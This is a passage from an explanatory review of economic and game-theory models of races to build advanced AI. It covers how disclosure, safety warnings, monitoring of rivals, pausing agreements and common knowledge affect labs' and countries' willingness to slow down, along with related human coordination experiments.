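1 / (1 + exp(−m(kA − kB))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

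Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Each wants to maximize its chance of winning multiplied by its level of safety. If they are equally capable, a lab that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε lowers the chance of a safe result by a fraction ε/s and raises its chance of winning by a fraction mε/2, where m measures how decisive the race is. The two effects balance when s is 2/m, so labs choose less safety in a more decisive race. The same calculation for unequal labs gives the following chances of disaster.

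| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 in score wins | Disaster if capabilities are equal | If one lab is 0.5 ahead | If one lab is 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 59% | 14% |

When m is 20, two labs that discover they are level will almost certainly cause a disaster, while two that discover a wide gap between them will probably avoid one. The gap matters less when m is 4. When m is 2, a wide gap slightly increases the risk, because the weaker lab skips some safety precautions to make up for its disadvantage and sometimes wins.

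Publishing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities to see which effect is larger. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. As a race becomes less decisive, labs that know they are level quickly become more careful. Labs with private information adjust more slowly, because a weak lab never finds out that it is too far behind to win and so keeps taking risks.

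An early draft of the paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI. The current gap between labs will probably decide the race if progress comes mostly from running known algorithms on more computing power, but a lab that is behind may get lucky if researchers still have to find the right algorithm. Decisiveness is therefore the most useful quantity to know before recommending transparency, though Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify. They suggest inferring it from how confident participants sound about the path ahead. They also fit the model to four historical cases, including the space race after Sputnik, but as illustrations rather than tests.

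If the losing lab's carelessness can also cause a disaster, they find that the race is more dangerous whatever the labs know, partly because each lab relies on the other to be careful. Their main result fits a suggestion in Bobtcheff (2025), a paper on the disclosure of negative results in science, that governments should deal with winner-takes-all competition first and regulate transparency only once competition is mild enough.

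### Knowing that the rival knows

In these models, "public" means that both labs' capabilities are common knowledge, and "private" means that neither lab knows the other's capability. Neither paper covers the case in between, where each lab knows the other's capability but doesn't know that its own is known, although spying could easily produce it.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* let us work out that case. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 both have a capability of 1.5. If capabilities are private, each chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75. Now suppose each steals the other's figures and believes its rival has not done the same. Each sees that they are equally capable and expects the other to choose 0.75. To win, each team would need only a slightly lower safety level, so if levels come in steps of 0.01, both choose 0.74. The chance of disaster therefore rises only from 25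 to 26 percent.

If each team also realizes that the other has stolen its figures, but thinks its own theft has gone unnoticed, each expects the other to choose a safety level of 0.74 and chooses 0.73 itself. Every further level of knowledge lowers safety by another 0.01. If both teams instead learn the figures from a joint announcement, nothing stops the undercutting, and safety falls almost to zero. Nearly all of this fall comes from the higher-order beliefs, since the teams already knew after the thefts that they were evenly matched.

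A chain this long occurs only when the race is very decisive. With m at 4, a lab that expects its rival to choose 0.75 chooses 0.64. A lab that expects 0.64 chooses 0.57, one that expects 0.57 chooses 0.54, and the sequence settles at 0.5. Most of the harm comes from the first two levels, so common knowledge of a tie would be only a little worse than a tie that each lab had discovered by spying and suspected the other of discovering too.

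### Safety warnings that hint at progress

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can act on it, for example by patching vulnerable software. The warning proves the danger without directly showing how advanced the lab's research is. But advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. Ding's opening example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

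In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the labs that find such evidence are advanced, meaning that they have reached a milestone a rival could still match. Lab A has the evidence, and lab B is its rival. Accelerating takes 3 from B's payoff, or 6 once the danger is confirmed, because rushing is then riskier. It adds 10 if A is advanced and nothing if A is not. After a warning, B therefore gains by accelerating only if it thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced.

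If B accelerates, A loses 3 if A is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead. Publishing also gives A a return of 4, but verifying the evidence and removing sensitive details has a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

If B accelerated after every warning, an advanced lab would publish only if its cost was below 1, and a less advanced lab only if its cost was below 3. Then 44 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, too few to make accelerating worthwhile. If B never accelerated, both kinds of lab would publish whenever their cost was below 4. Then 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, enough to make accelerating worthwhile.

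The outcome lies between these, with B accelerating after 60.6 percent of warnings. At that rate, exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced labs, and B gains nothing by changing its behavior. Ding shows that a similar proportion can arise without any rival choosing at random, if rivals have different costs of accelerating, so that some respond and others don't.

Among labs with evidence of danger, 18.2 percent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28.3 percent of the less advanced ones. An advanced lab and a less advanced one can have the same evidence and stand to lose the same amount by publishing, yet only the less advanced one will publish. This happens when the loss is 3, for instance.

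B's restraint depends on higher-order beliefs. If B learned of the evidence from a leak that A had no part in, it would think A had a 70 percent chance of being advanced and would certainly accelerate. B discounts a voluntary warning because it knows that A expected a reaction and that an advanced lab had more reason to fear one. A law requiring labs to publish every dangerous finding would remove that discount, so B would accelerate after each report.

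If the return to publishing is 1 or less, there is another equilibrium in which no lab warns, because each expects B to take any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because less advanced labs would gain from warning under a wider range of B's possible reactions than advanced labs would. B should therefore suspect that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced lab.

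### Paying for warnings

Governments might want to reward labs for reporting dangers. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders respond to it, but if B accelerates, the probability rises by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce accidents overall only if B accelerates after fewer than three-quarters of them.

Of the return of 4, 0.75 comes from the reduced risk of an accident that would hurt A, and 3.25 comes from an outside reward. Raising the reward to bring the return to 7 would persuade more labs to publish, and B would accelerate each time one did. Informing defenders confidentially, without informing B, has a very different effect.

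| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a dangerous finding | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Less advanced labs that report one | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Share of public warnings from advanced labs | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a public warning | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

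With a return of 7, each warning adds one percentage point to the risk, and there are more warnings. Yet someone checking the published warnings would find that all of them are genuine and that almost the same share comes from advanced labs. A larger reward draws more advanced labs into reporting, which makes B keener to accelerate, but B's acceleration then deters some of those labs. As a result, the mix of warnings stays nearly constant while the race speeds up. Accident risk in the example is lowest with a modest reward of 1.725, when B accelerates after 37.5 percent of warnings.

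If a lab gets no outside reward for publishing a warning, the warnings it volunteers must lower the risk of an accident. Its only reason to publish is that an accident would harm it. An accident caused by B's haste would harm it just as much, and publishing also means paying for verification and losing some of its lead. The lab therefore publishes only if the protection is worth more to it than the added danger from B's haste.

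This argument may apply to few real announcements because, as Ding notes, publicity counts as an outside reward, and a warning about a powerful model also advertises the model. The argument also fails if the warning protects the lab's own users while the acceleration endangers people whose losses the lab ignores.

The confidential channel works by giving advanced labs another way to report. Its payoff is 3.75 rather than 4 because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced lab that uses it gives up 0.25 but avoids the loss of 3 it would suffer if B accelerated. If B accelerated after more than 8.3 percent (0.25/3) of public warnings, every advanced lab would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, and B would have no reason to accelerate. B therefore settles on accelerating after 8.3 percent of public warnings, and about a third of the advanced labs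 that report do so confidentially. No lab would use the channel if its payoff were more than about 1.8 below that of publishing.

All these figures come from payoffs that Ding chose to illustrate the model, so they can't be used to estimate how often real labs respond to warnings. The model also leaves out the test scores that companies tend to publish alongside a warning, from which rivals learn about progress directly.

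### Revealing a lead to discourage a rival

A lab might also reveal its progress in the hope that its rival will give up. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and that decide at every moment how hard to work. He begins with the case where each firm's progress is common knowledge. Suppose the patent is worth 1, a level of effort e produces breakthroughs at rate e and costs e²/2 per unit of time, and the firms don't discount the future. His equations then give these levels of effort:

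| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm without a breakthrough works about 30 percent less hard once its rival has one, while a firm that already has one works about 75 percent harder once its rival catches up. Revealing a breakthrough therefore discourages a rival that is behind but spurs on a rival that has secretly caught up.

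If progress is private, a firm with a breakthrough has to guess which kind of rival it faces. Kocourek assumes that firms can prove a breakthrough without giving away how they made it, and finds that they reveal it at once only when research is hard, because the rival is then likely to be behind and to stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, firms never reveal a breakthrough, because the rival will soon catch up and would then work harder. At moderate difficulty, each firm would like the other to reveal first.

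Once one firm has disclosed a breakthrough, the other never discloses its own. The first-order belief that the other firm is ahead is enough to discourage a rival. But when the silent firm makes its own breakthrough, it knows that the race is level, while the firm that disclosed has to choose its effort without knowing whether it has lost its lead. The silent firm takes advantage of this. Firms do better on average when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory or impossible.

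According to Ding, two newer papers also find that disclosure can deter rivals. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and co-authors (2026) consider milestones that show both that a goal is achievable and that the leader is further ahead, and find that firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004) finds that a leader may publish results that help its rival, because this shows commitment to the project and may induce the rival to quit.

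These results are compatible with Ding's, because he assumes that the rival can still overcome the lead. In his model, accelerating is worth more to B when A is advanced. If A's lead were insurmountable, accelerating would be worth less to B, and evidence of A's progress would discourage it. Whether a rival accelerates or gives up therefore depends mainly on how much it thinks extra effort would improve its chance of winning. An AI company that announces a breakthrough to several competitors at once may well discourage the weakest and lead the closest to accelerate.

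A rival's response also depends on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. A government that considered a rival's victory intolerable might take desperate risks if it learned how far behind it was.

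### Deliberate ambiguity and shared methods

Leaving a rival unsure can be useful. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction can refuse inspections by a big power. The resulting doubt partly substitutes for real weapons, so the small power has less reason to build them, and ambiguity can reduce proliferation. But because the big power is unsure, it may attack a country that has no weapons or leave alone one that has them.

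Ambiguity of this kind rests on higher-order beliefs. If only armed countries refused inspections, refusing would reveal that a country was armed. Refusal leaves doubt because the big power understands that an unarmed country might also refuse, in order to look armed. An AI lab's silence about its internal models is also ambiguous because the lab may have no credible way to show that it lacks a capability, as Kocourek assumes for his firms, even though it can demonstrate one it has. Whether the lab benefits from the doubt depends again on its rivals. Rivals that would give up if they faced a large lead may be deterred by suspecting one, while those that would chase it may speed up even though there is no lead.

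In most of these models, a lab can reveal that it has a capability without revealing how to build it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead by working faster, but each would still bear the added danger from its own research, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most rapid period of AI progress in 18 months, and a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months.

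Labs probably wouldn't share their findings so freely by choice. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. The bigger the prize for reaching advanced AI first, the less likely a lab is to share findings that would help its rivals get there.

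## Models of stopping when rivals watch each other

If labs can watch each other, one can stop and the other can respond, whereas labs that choose at the same time can only guess what their rivals will do. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), works out how quickly a firm must notice that its rival has stopped, and how far it must trust that rival, before stopping makes sense.

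### Stopping for good

In the model, two firms develop AI at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends only on the leader's capability. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

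Suppose that development raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Let λ be the rate of disaster, which rises as the leader advances. If one firm has already stopped, the other gains α by continuing but loses λ, so it stops when λ reaches α.

Now suppose that λ has reached α while both firms are still developing, and that each sees at once if the other stops. If firm A stops, B will be the only one left, so B will stop too. A can therefore end the race immediately. Carrying on wouldn't be worthwhile for A at this level of risk even if B stood still and let A pull ahead, and A gains still less if B carries on as well. So A stops, and B reasons in the same way. Neither firm goes beyond this point in any equilibrium.

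Fudenberg and Koh assume common knowledge that both firms are rational, but their argument requires only that each firm know the other would stop if it were the only one left. They point out that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each extra firm adds another level of required knowledge. With three firms, the first to stop must know that the second knows that the third would stop.

The firms still keep developing for longer than they would like. When both develop, each firm's profits grow at only α − β, so both would be better off stopping together once the risk λ reached that level. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, they would like to stop at a risk of 0.25 but continue until it reaches 0.5. Between those levels they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 0.5 they are in a stag hunt. Watching each other lets them stop together in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

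### How fast news has to travel

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The speed of news, ω, is one divided by the average delay. If the average delay is three months, ω is 4 per year. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing.

To find out how slowly the news can arrive, they assume a constant λ higher than α, so that each firm would stop if it knew the other had. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. Racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) years of current profit, because profits grow at α − β while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value at r + λ.

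A firm that stops first sees its profits shrink at rate β, and the risk continues, until the news reaches its rival. The rival then stops, and the first firm's remaining profits are safe and constant, which makes each dollar of yearly profit worth 1/r. Altogether, stopping first is worth (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω). This is more than the value of racing forever if ω is greater than

rα / (λ − α + β).

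In the paper's example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. The news can therefore take up to 15 years on average, even though the race ends in disaster after one year on average. At the threshold, the news has a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is still worthwhile because a safe joint stop is worth ten years of profit, while racing forever is worth 1.2 years. The threshold rises, so the news must arrive faster, if firms are less patient, development is more profitable or the danger is smaller.

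When news is slower than the threshold, racing forever and stopping together at once are both equilibria. When news is faster, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may still race for a while, because each would rather stop second, after gaining a lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overrun is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

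### Rivals that might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would respond to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They express trust in a rival's rationality as odds. Their main illustration uses odds of 0.09, or a probability of about 8.3 percent.

The firms can stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on a date when each expects the other to. With the same payoffs as before, the paper's formulas give these requirements:

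| Speed of news | Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result if trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together and never stopping are both equilibria |
| 1 | 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 4 | 3 months | 28.6% | 6.3% | Stopping first beats racing forever |

If firms trust each other too little to stop either together or first, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In a middle zone, they trust each other enough to stop together but not enough to stop first, so they may stop immediately or never. In the high zone, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, and a race that is certain never to end is no longer an equilibrium. The middle zone exists only when news is slow, and in this example it disappears when ω reaches about 0.91.

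Faster news makes stopping first easier because the rival responds sooner, but it makes stopping together harder because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. If the rival is the type that never stops, waiting saves a firm the 0.44 years of profit it would lose by stopping alone. If the rival is rational and has stopped, waiting prolongs the danger.

When news takes four years on average to arrive, waiting costs a firm 5.9 years of profit if its rival is rational. With trust at 8.3 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.49 years of profit and the expected gain is 0.40, so the firm stops on the agreed date. When news takes only one year, waiting against a rational rival costs 3.1 years of profit. The expected cost falls to 0.26, which is less than the expected gain, so the firm and its rival both wait and neither stops.

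At odds of 0.09, stopping together fails once ω exceeds about 0.43 (an average delay of about 28 months), and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω exceeds about 1.79 (about 7 months). Better monitoring that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore do harm, because developers that might have stopped together would be certain to race.

Even with instant news, two rational firms will always race to disaster if trust is below 4.7 percent. When trust is 8.3 percent, the chance that they never stop is at most 30 percent, and when it is 50 percent, the chance is at most 0.2 percent. These levels of trust are far below the two-thirds that labs needed in the earlier stag hunt, because here a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

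### Firms that can slow down and resume

Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on how far the firms go no longer holds if firms can pause and start again, as real companies can. The threat of resuming could deter racing and help firms stop earlier, but it could also keep them racing past the limit.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take up this possibility in a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written as industry leaders were calling for AI companies to "pace the frontier". In their model, each firm can choose any speed from zero to full speed at every moment. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm races by developing at full speed and paces by staying level with safety research.

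Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 8 percent and lowers its rival's by 4 percent, that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same no matter how far the leader is ahead of safety research. The paper's conditions then give three ranges.

| Yearly risk while ahead of safety research | Stable outcomes for two level firms |
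|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing |
| 2% to 4% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 4% | Pacing |

Each firm's profits grow two percentage points faster if both race than if both pace. When the risk is below 2 percent, both are therefore better off racing, and no agreement to pace would last. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up four percentage points of profit growth but avoids the danger until the rival catches up. When the risk is above 4 percent, the leader is better off pacing, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium.

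If the firms had to choose a speed only once, the middle range would be a prisoner's dilemma. A firm whose rival paced would gain four points of growth by racing, at a risk of less than 4 percent. Pacing can last in this range because each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if it sees the other start racing. Racing is also stable, as in a stag hunt. With permanent stops, watching did not resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that had stopped could not retaliate.

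Faster safety research helps because firms then lose less by pacing. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the table would fall to 1 and 2 percent. Firms also have to start pacing in time. At a risk of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms do better to race than to wait if safety research would need more than about 2.6 years to catch up with them.

### Hidden internal models

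Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can work at full speed throughout the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

The lag matters only when the risk is in the middle range. Below that range, firms won't pace however open they are, and above it, they can sustain pacing with any lag. Within the range, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some maximum. With the numbers above, that maximum is about eight years for a risk of 3 percent, three and a half years for 2.5 percent, and under eight months for 2.1 percent.

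The longest tolerable lag is much shorter when profits depend heavily on being ahead. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 80 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 76 percent. Two firms that race together gain no more than before, but at a risk of 3 percent the longest tolerable lag falls from eight years to under four months.

This is an argument for letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that METR, an organization that tests AI models, could do this. The argument concerns openness about what a firm is doing now, whereas the disclosure models in the previous section mostly concerned revealing a lead. The model assumes that only deployed systems can cause a disaster, so it leaves out any danger from internal systems.

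### Uneven rivals, extra rivals and secret restarts

Both papers assume two firms with the same payoffs. Having more firms probably makes restraint harder. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In large enough markets, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Gan also finds, in his model of commercial labs, that each lab races harder when there are more of them. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way. But firms in these two models cannot watch each other and respond, so the results do not refute the backward reasoning in *Racing to Ruin*.

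A rival might also attack instead of racing or stopping. Root allows for preemptive strikes between the United States and China and finds that they make the rivalry less stable. Seeing a competitor's progress clearly might then help a country choose when to attack.

Secret restarts are a problem for any pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines that two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. The follower has been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas, which help less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up in secret. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After a year, a secret project would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. The countries could have common knowledge of what each side's models can do and still miss this change, because the models stay the same.

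In Gan's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, breaking it without an answer from the rival is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country will keep the pause if there is at least a 32 percent chance that its rival would detect a violation in time to respond. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring. By month 18.9, the monitoring costs as much as the countries gain from the pause. If the leader needs a month to restart its own program, this happens at month 14.8.

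Evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause is not worth the cost of monitoring even at the start. Halving that cost would make the pause worthwhile. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, but the time to respond shrinks over the pause in every version he tries. Fudenberg and Koh assume identical firms, which in this respect makes restraint harder.

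Gan also finds that extreme danger can undermine a pause. In a scenario where a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, high risk makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that breaks away risks the catastrophe too.

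Finally, *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm left alone stops only when α is no more than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the existing risk and λ′ is the rate at which further development raises it. With r at 0.1, α at 0.5 and λ′ at 0.06, a firm facing almost no existing risk would stop, because the ratio is about 0.6, which is above α. If the existing risk were 0.1, the ratio would be 0.3 and the firm would continue. Firms already facing severe danger have less of a future to protect, so learning that today's systems are more dangerous than they thought could prolong the race.

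### If the firms disagree about the danger

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the firms know and agree on how dangerous each level of capability is. Real estimates vary widely, even among experts, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares language models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

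Two firms that disagree about the risk can still both stop, provided the more worried firm is willing to stop first and the other is worried enough to follow. In the example with permanent stops, suppose that firm A puts the yearly rate of disaster at 1 and firm B puts it at 0.6. Both figures are above α, so each firm would stop on learning that the other had. A is willing to stop first if ω is above 1/15, while B requires at least 1/7. If ω is 0.1, A can stop first, and B will stop when it learns that A has.

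If B's estimate is below α, B will continue even after A stops. A cannot reduce the danger by stopping, so it races too, however alarmed it is. When the risk rises with capability, the backward reasoning still leads both firms to stop at some point, but the less worried firm determines that point. If B thinks the risk is a tenth of what A thinks, both continue until A's estimate of the risk is ten times the level at which A would have wanted to stop.

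The trust zones also remain, but their interpretation changes. A rational rival may refuse to stop because it thinks the danger is small, so trust depends on what one firm thinks the other believes about the danger. Publishing evidence of danger could raise trust, but only if each firm expects the other to find it convincing. *Why They Disagree* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they will. It traces a dispute between a prominent optimist and a prominent pessimist partly to a disagreement over what counts as evidence, specifically whether arguments about existential risk can be tested at all.

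Pacing is more fragile, because each firm has to prefer it to racing given its own estimate of the risk. In the example where pacing requires a yearly risk of at least 2 percent, it fails if one firm puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 1 percent. If their estimates are 3 and 2.5 percent, pacing can last, but only with a lag of at most three and a half years, the longest the less worried firm will tolerate. The firms also have to agree on how far safety research has advanced. Otherwise, a firm that thinks it is pacing may appear to its rival to be racing, and the rival will respond by racing.

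## Experiments that vary who knows what

The models in the last three sections mostly assume that players reason about each other without error and to any depth. Experimenters have tested how real people behave, usually by offering volunteers money and varying what they know, or what they know about each other's knowledge.

### A messenger and a loudspeaker

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, 2014) reports an experiment using an online game with the structure of a stag hunt. One player was a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with the other, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more, but only if both players tried it.

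With private knowledge, a player learned that working together would pay more but not whether the partner had heard this. With secondary knowledge, the player also learned that the partner knew, and with tertiary knowledge, that the partner knew that the player knew. With common knowledge, everyone heard the information at once over a loudspeaker. In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, about 50 percent when they had shared knowledge (secondary or tertiary), and 85 percent when they had common knowledge.

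Restraint in the labs' stag hunt requires a two-thirds chance that the rival will also hold back. If rivals behaved like these participants, the chance would be below two-thirds with shared knowledge and above it with common knowledge. However, the payoffs mattered less than the models suggest. Thomas said that the rate of cooperation with private knowledge stayed near 15 percent even when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of players.

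Later experiments found similar effects outside markets. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker, 2019) reviews studies of innuendo, charity, moral condemnation, self-conscious emotions and bystanders deciding whether to help. It argues that people also use the distinction strategically. For example, an innuendo can convey a proposal that both people understand without making it common knowledge.

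In *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, Deutchman (2023) studied groups that had to raise a minimum amount between them. Common knowledge of that amount increased contributions because people became more confident that others would contribute.

### Many levels of belief or a single cue

These results don't show that anyone reasons through a chain of beliefs. A loudspeaker could prompt people to cooperate without such reasoning, much as a full moon prompts corals to spawn together. A long chain of reasoning is an unlikely explanation because Deutchman found that children can use common knowledge to coordinate by the age of six, when many are only just learning to follow what one person thinks another person thinks.

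In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked people directly about the levels. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two people, Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, the two stood together and saw a car crash. In another, Sally's roommate told her about the crash and mentioned that Edward had seen it, but Edward didn't know that Sally had heard.

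When the event was public, participants were 88 percent confident on average that Edward knew about it. Their confidence fell to 76 percent for a belief with two levels of embedding ("Sally knows I'm aware of the crash") and was still 73 percent for one with six. They then saw a sentence with 18 levels, too many to follow. Sixty-three percent said such a belief was justified however long the chain when the event was public, compared with 23 percent for the one-sided version.

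In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two guards who saw a coffee spill. The figures for the 18-level sentence were 89.5 percent when the guards could see each other and 17.5 percent when neither knew the other had seen the spill.

People therefore seem to take the public event as a single cue and infer the levels from it when asked. This is close to Lewis's account, in which a few conditions generate the whole chain. It also suggests that AI developers can gain common knowledge from an event they all recognize as public, even if their executives aren't unusually sophisticated.

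But a substantial minority thought something was common knowledge when it was not. Executives who make the same mistake might treat a leaked document that each read alone as if they had all read it together. They would then expect a response from rivals who might not know that anyone else had seen it.

### Does coordination unravel?

In the electronic mail game, two labs can each know of a danger, know that the other knows, and so on for a thousand levels, and still race. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested a similar argument on 802 people. In its scenario, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

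Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether her colleague arrives at 8:40 or 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and not know this. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge. If going to the office is safer at 8:50, the same reasoning makes it safer at 8:40, then at 8:30, and so on back to the earliest arrival.

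The main experiment had 680 online participants, who started with $10 each and played up to ten rounds. A confident player lost one or two cents when both players made the same choice and as much as $9.21 when their choices differed. Two players who always went to the office were guaranteed to keep $9.80 each, but players kept an average of $2.36.

Across the main experiment and two smaller ones with students, about 90 percent of people went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did when they arrived at 8:50. These rates hardly changed over the rounds. When asked afterwards what arrival time would make the canteen safe, fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that no time would. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89 percent said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

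Coordination did not unravel as far as the argument implies. But a mismatch hurt both players, including the one who went to the office. With these penalties, a confident player should go to the canteen if her colleague is at least about 50 percent likely to be there. At 8:40, that chance was about 70 percent, given how people played. Pairs would have done far better if both players had always chosen the office, but a player who did so alone would have lost money.

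In the labs' stag hunt, a lab suffers only if it holds back while the others race, so racing is safer than choosing the office was in this experiment. Coordination might therefore unravel further among labs than it did among these colleagues.

### Slightly different readings of the same number

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, examined the prediction that slightly different private readings leave only one stable outcome. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions in which 345 students played in groups of 15. Each student chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky option. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise.

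Y was equally likely to be anything from 10 to 90, and success required fewer people when Y was high. In public sessions, everyone saw Y. In private sessions, each student saw a different number within 10 points of it. Most students settled on a cutoff and took the risk only above it, so a lower cutoff means more willingness to cooperate. These are the average cutoffs in sessions with first-time participants:

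| Safe payoff | People needed if Y is 40 | Best cutoff for the group | Predicted with private readings | Observed with private readings | Observed when Y was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 of 15 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 10 of 15 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 6 of 15 | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 10 of 15 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private readings, students behaved much as the theory predicted when the safe payoff was 20. When the safe payoff was 50, they were much more willing to take the risk than it predicted. They still responded to payoff changes in the direction the theory implies, unlike the butchers and bakers with private knowledge.

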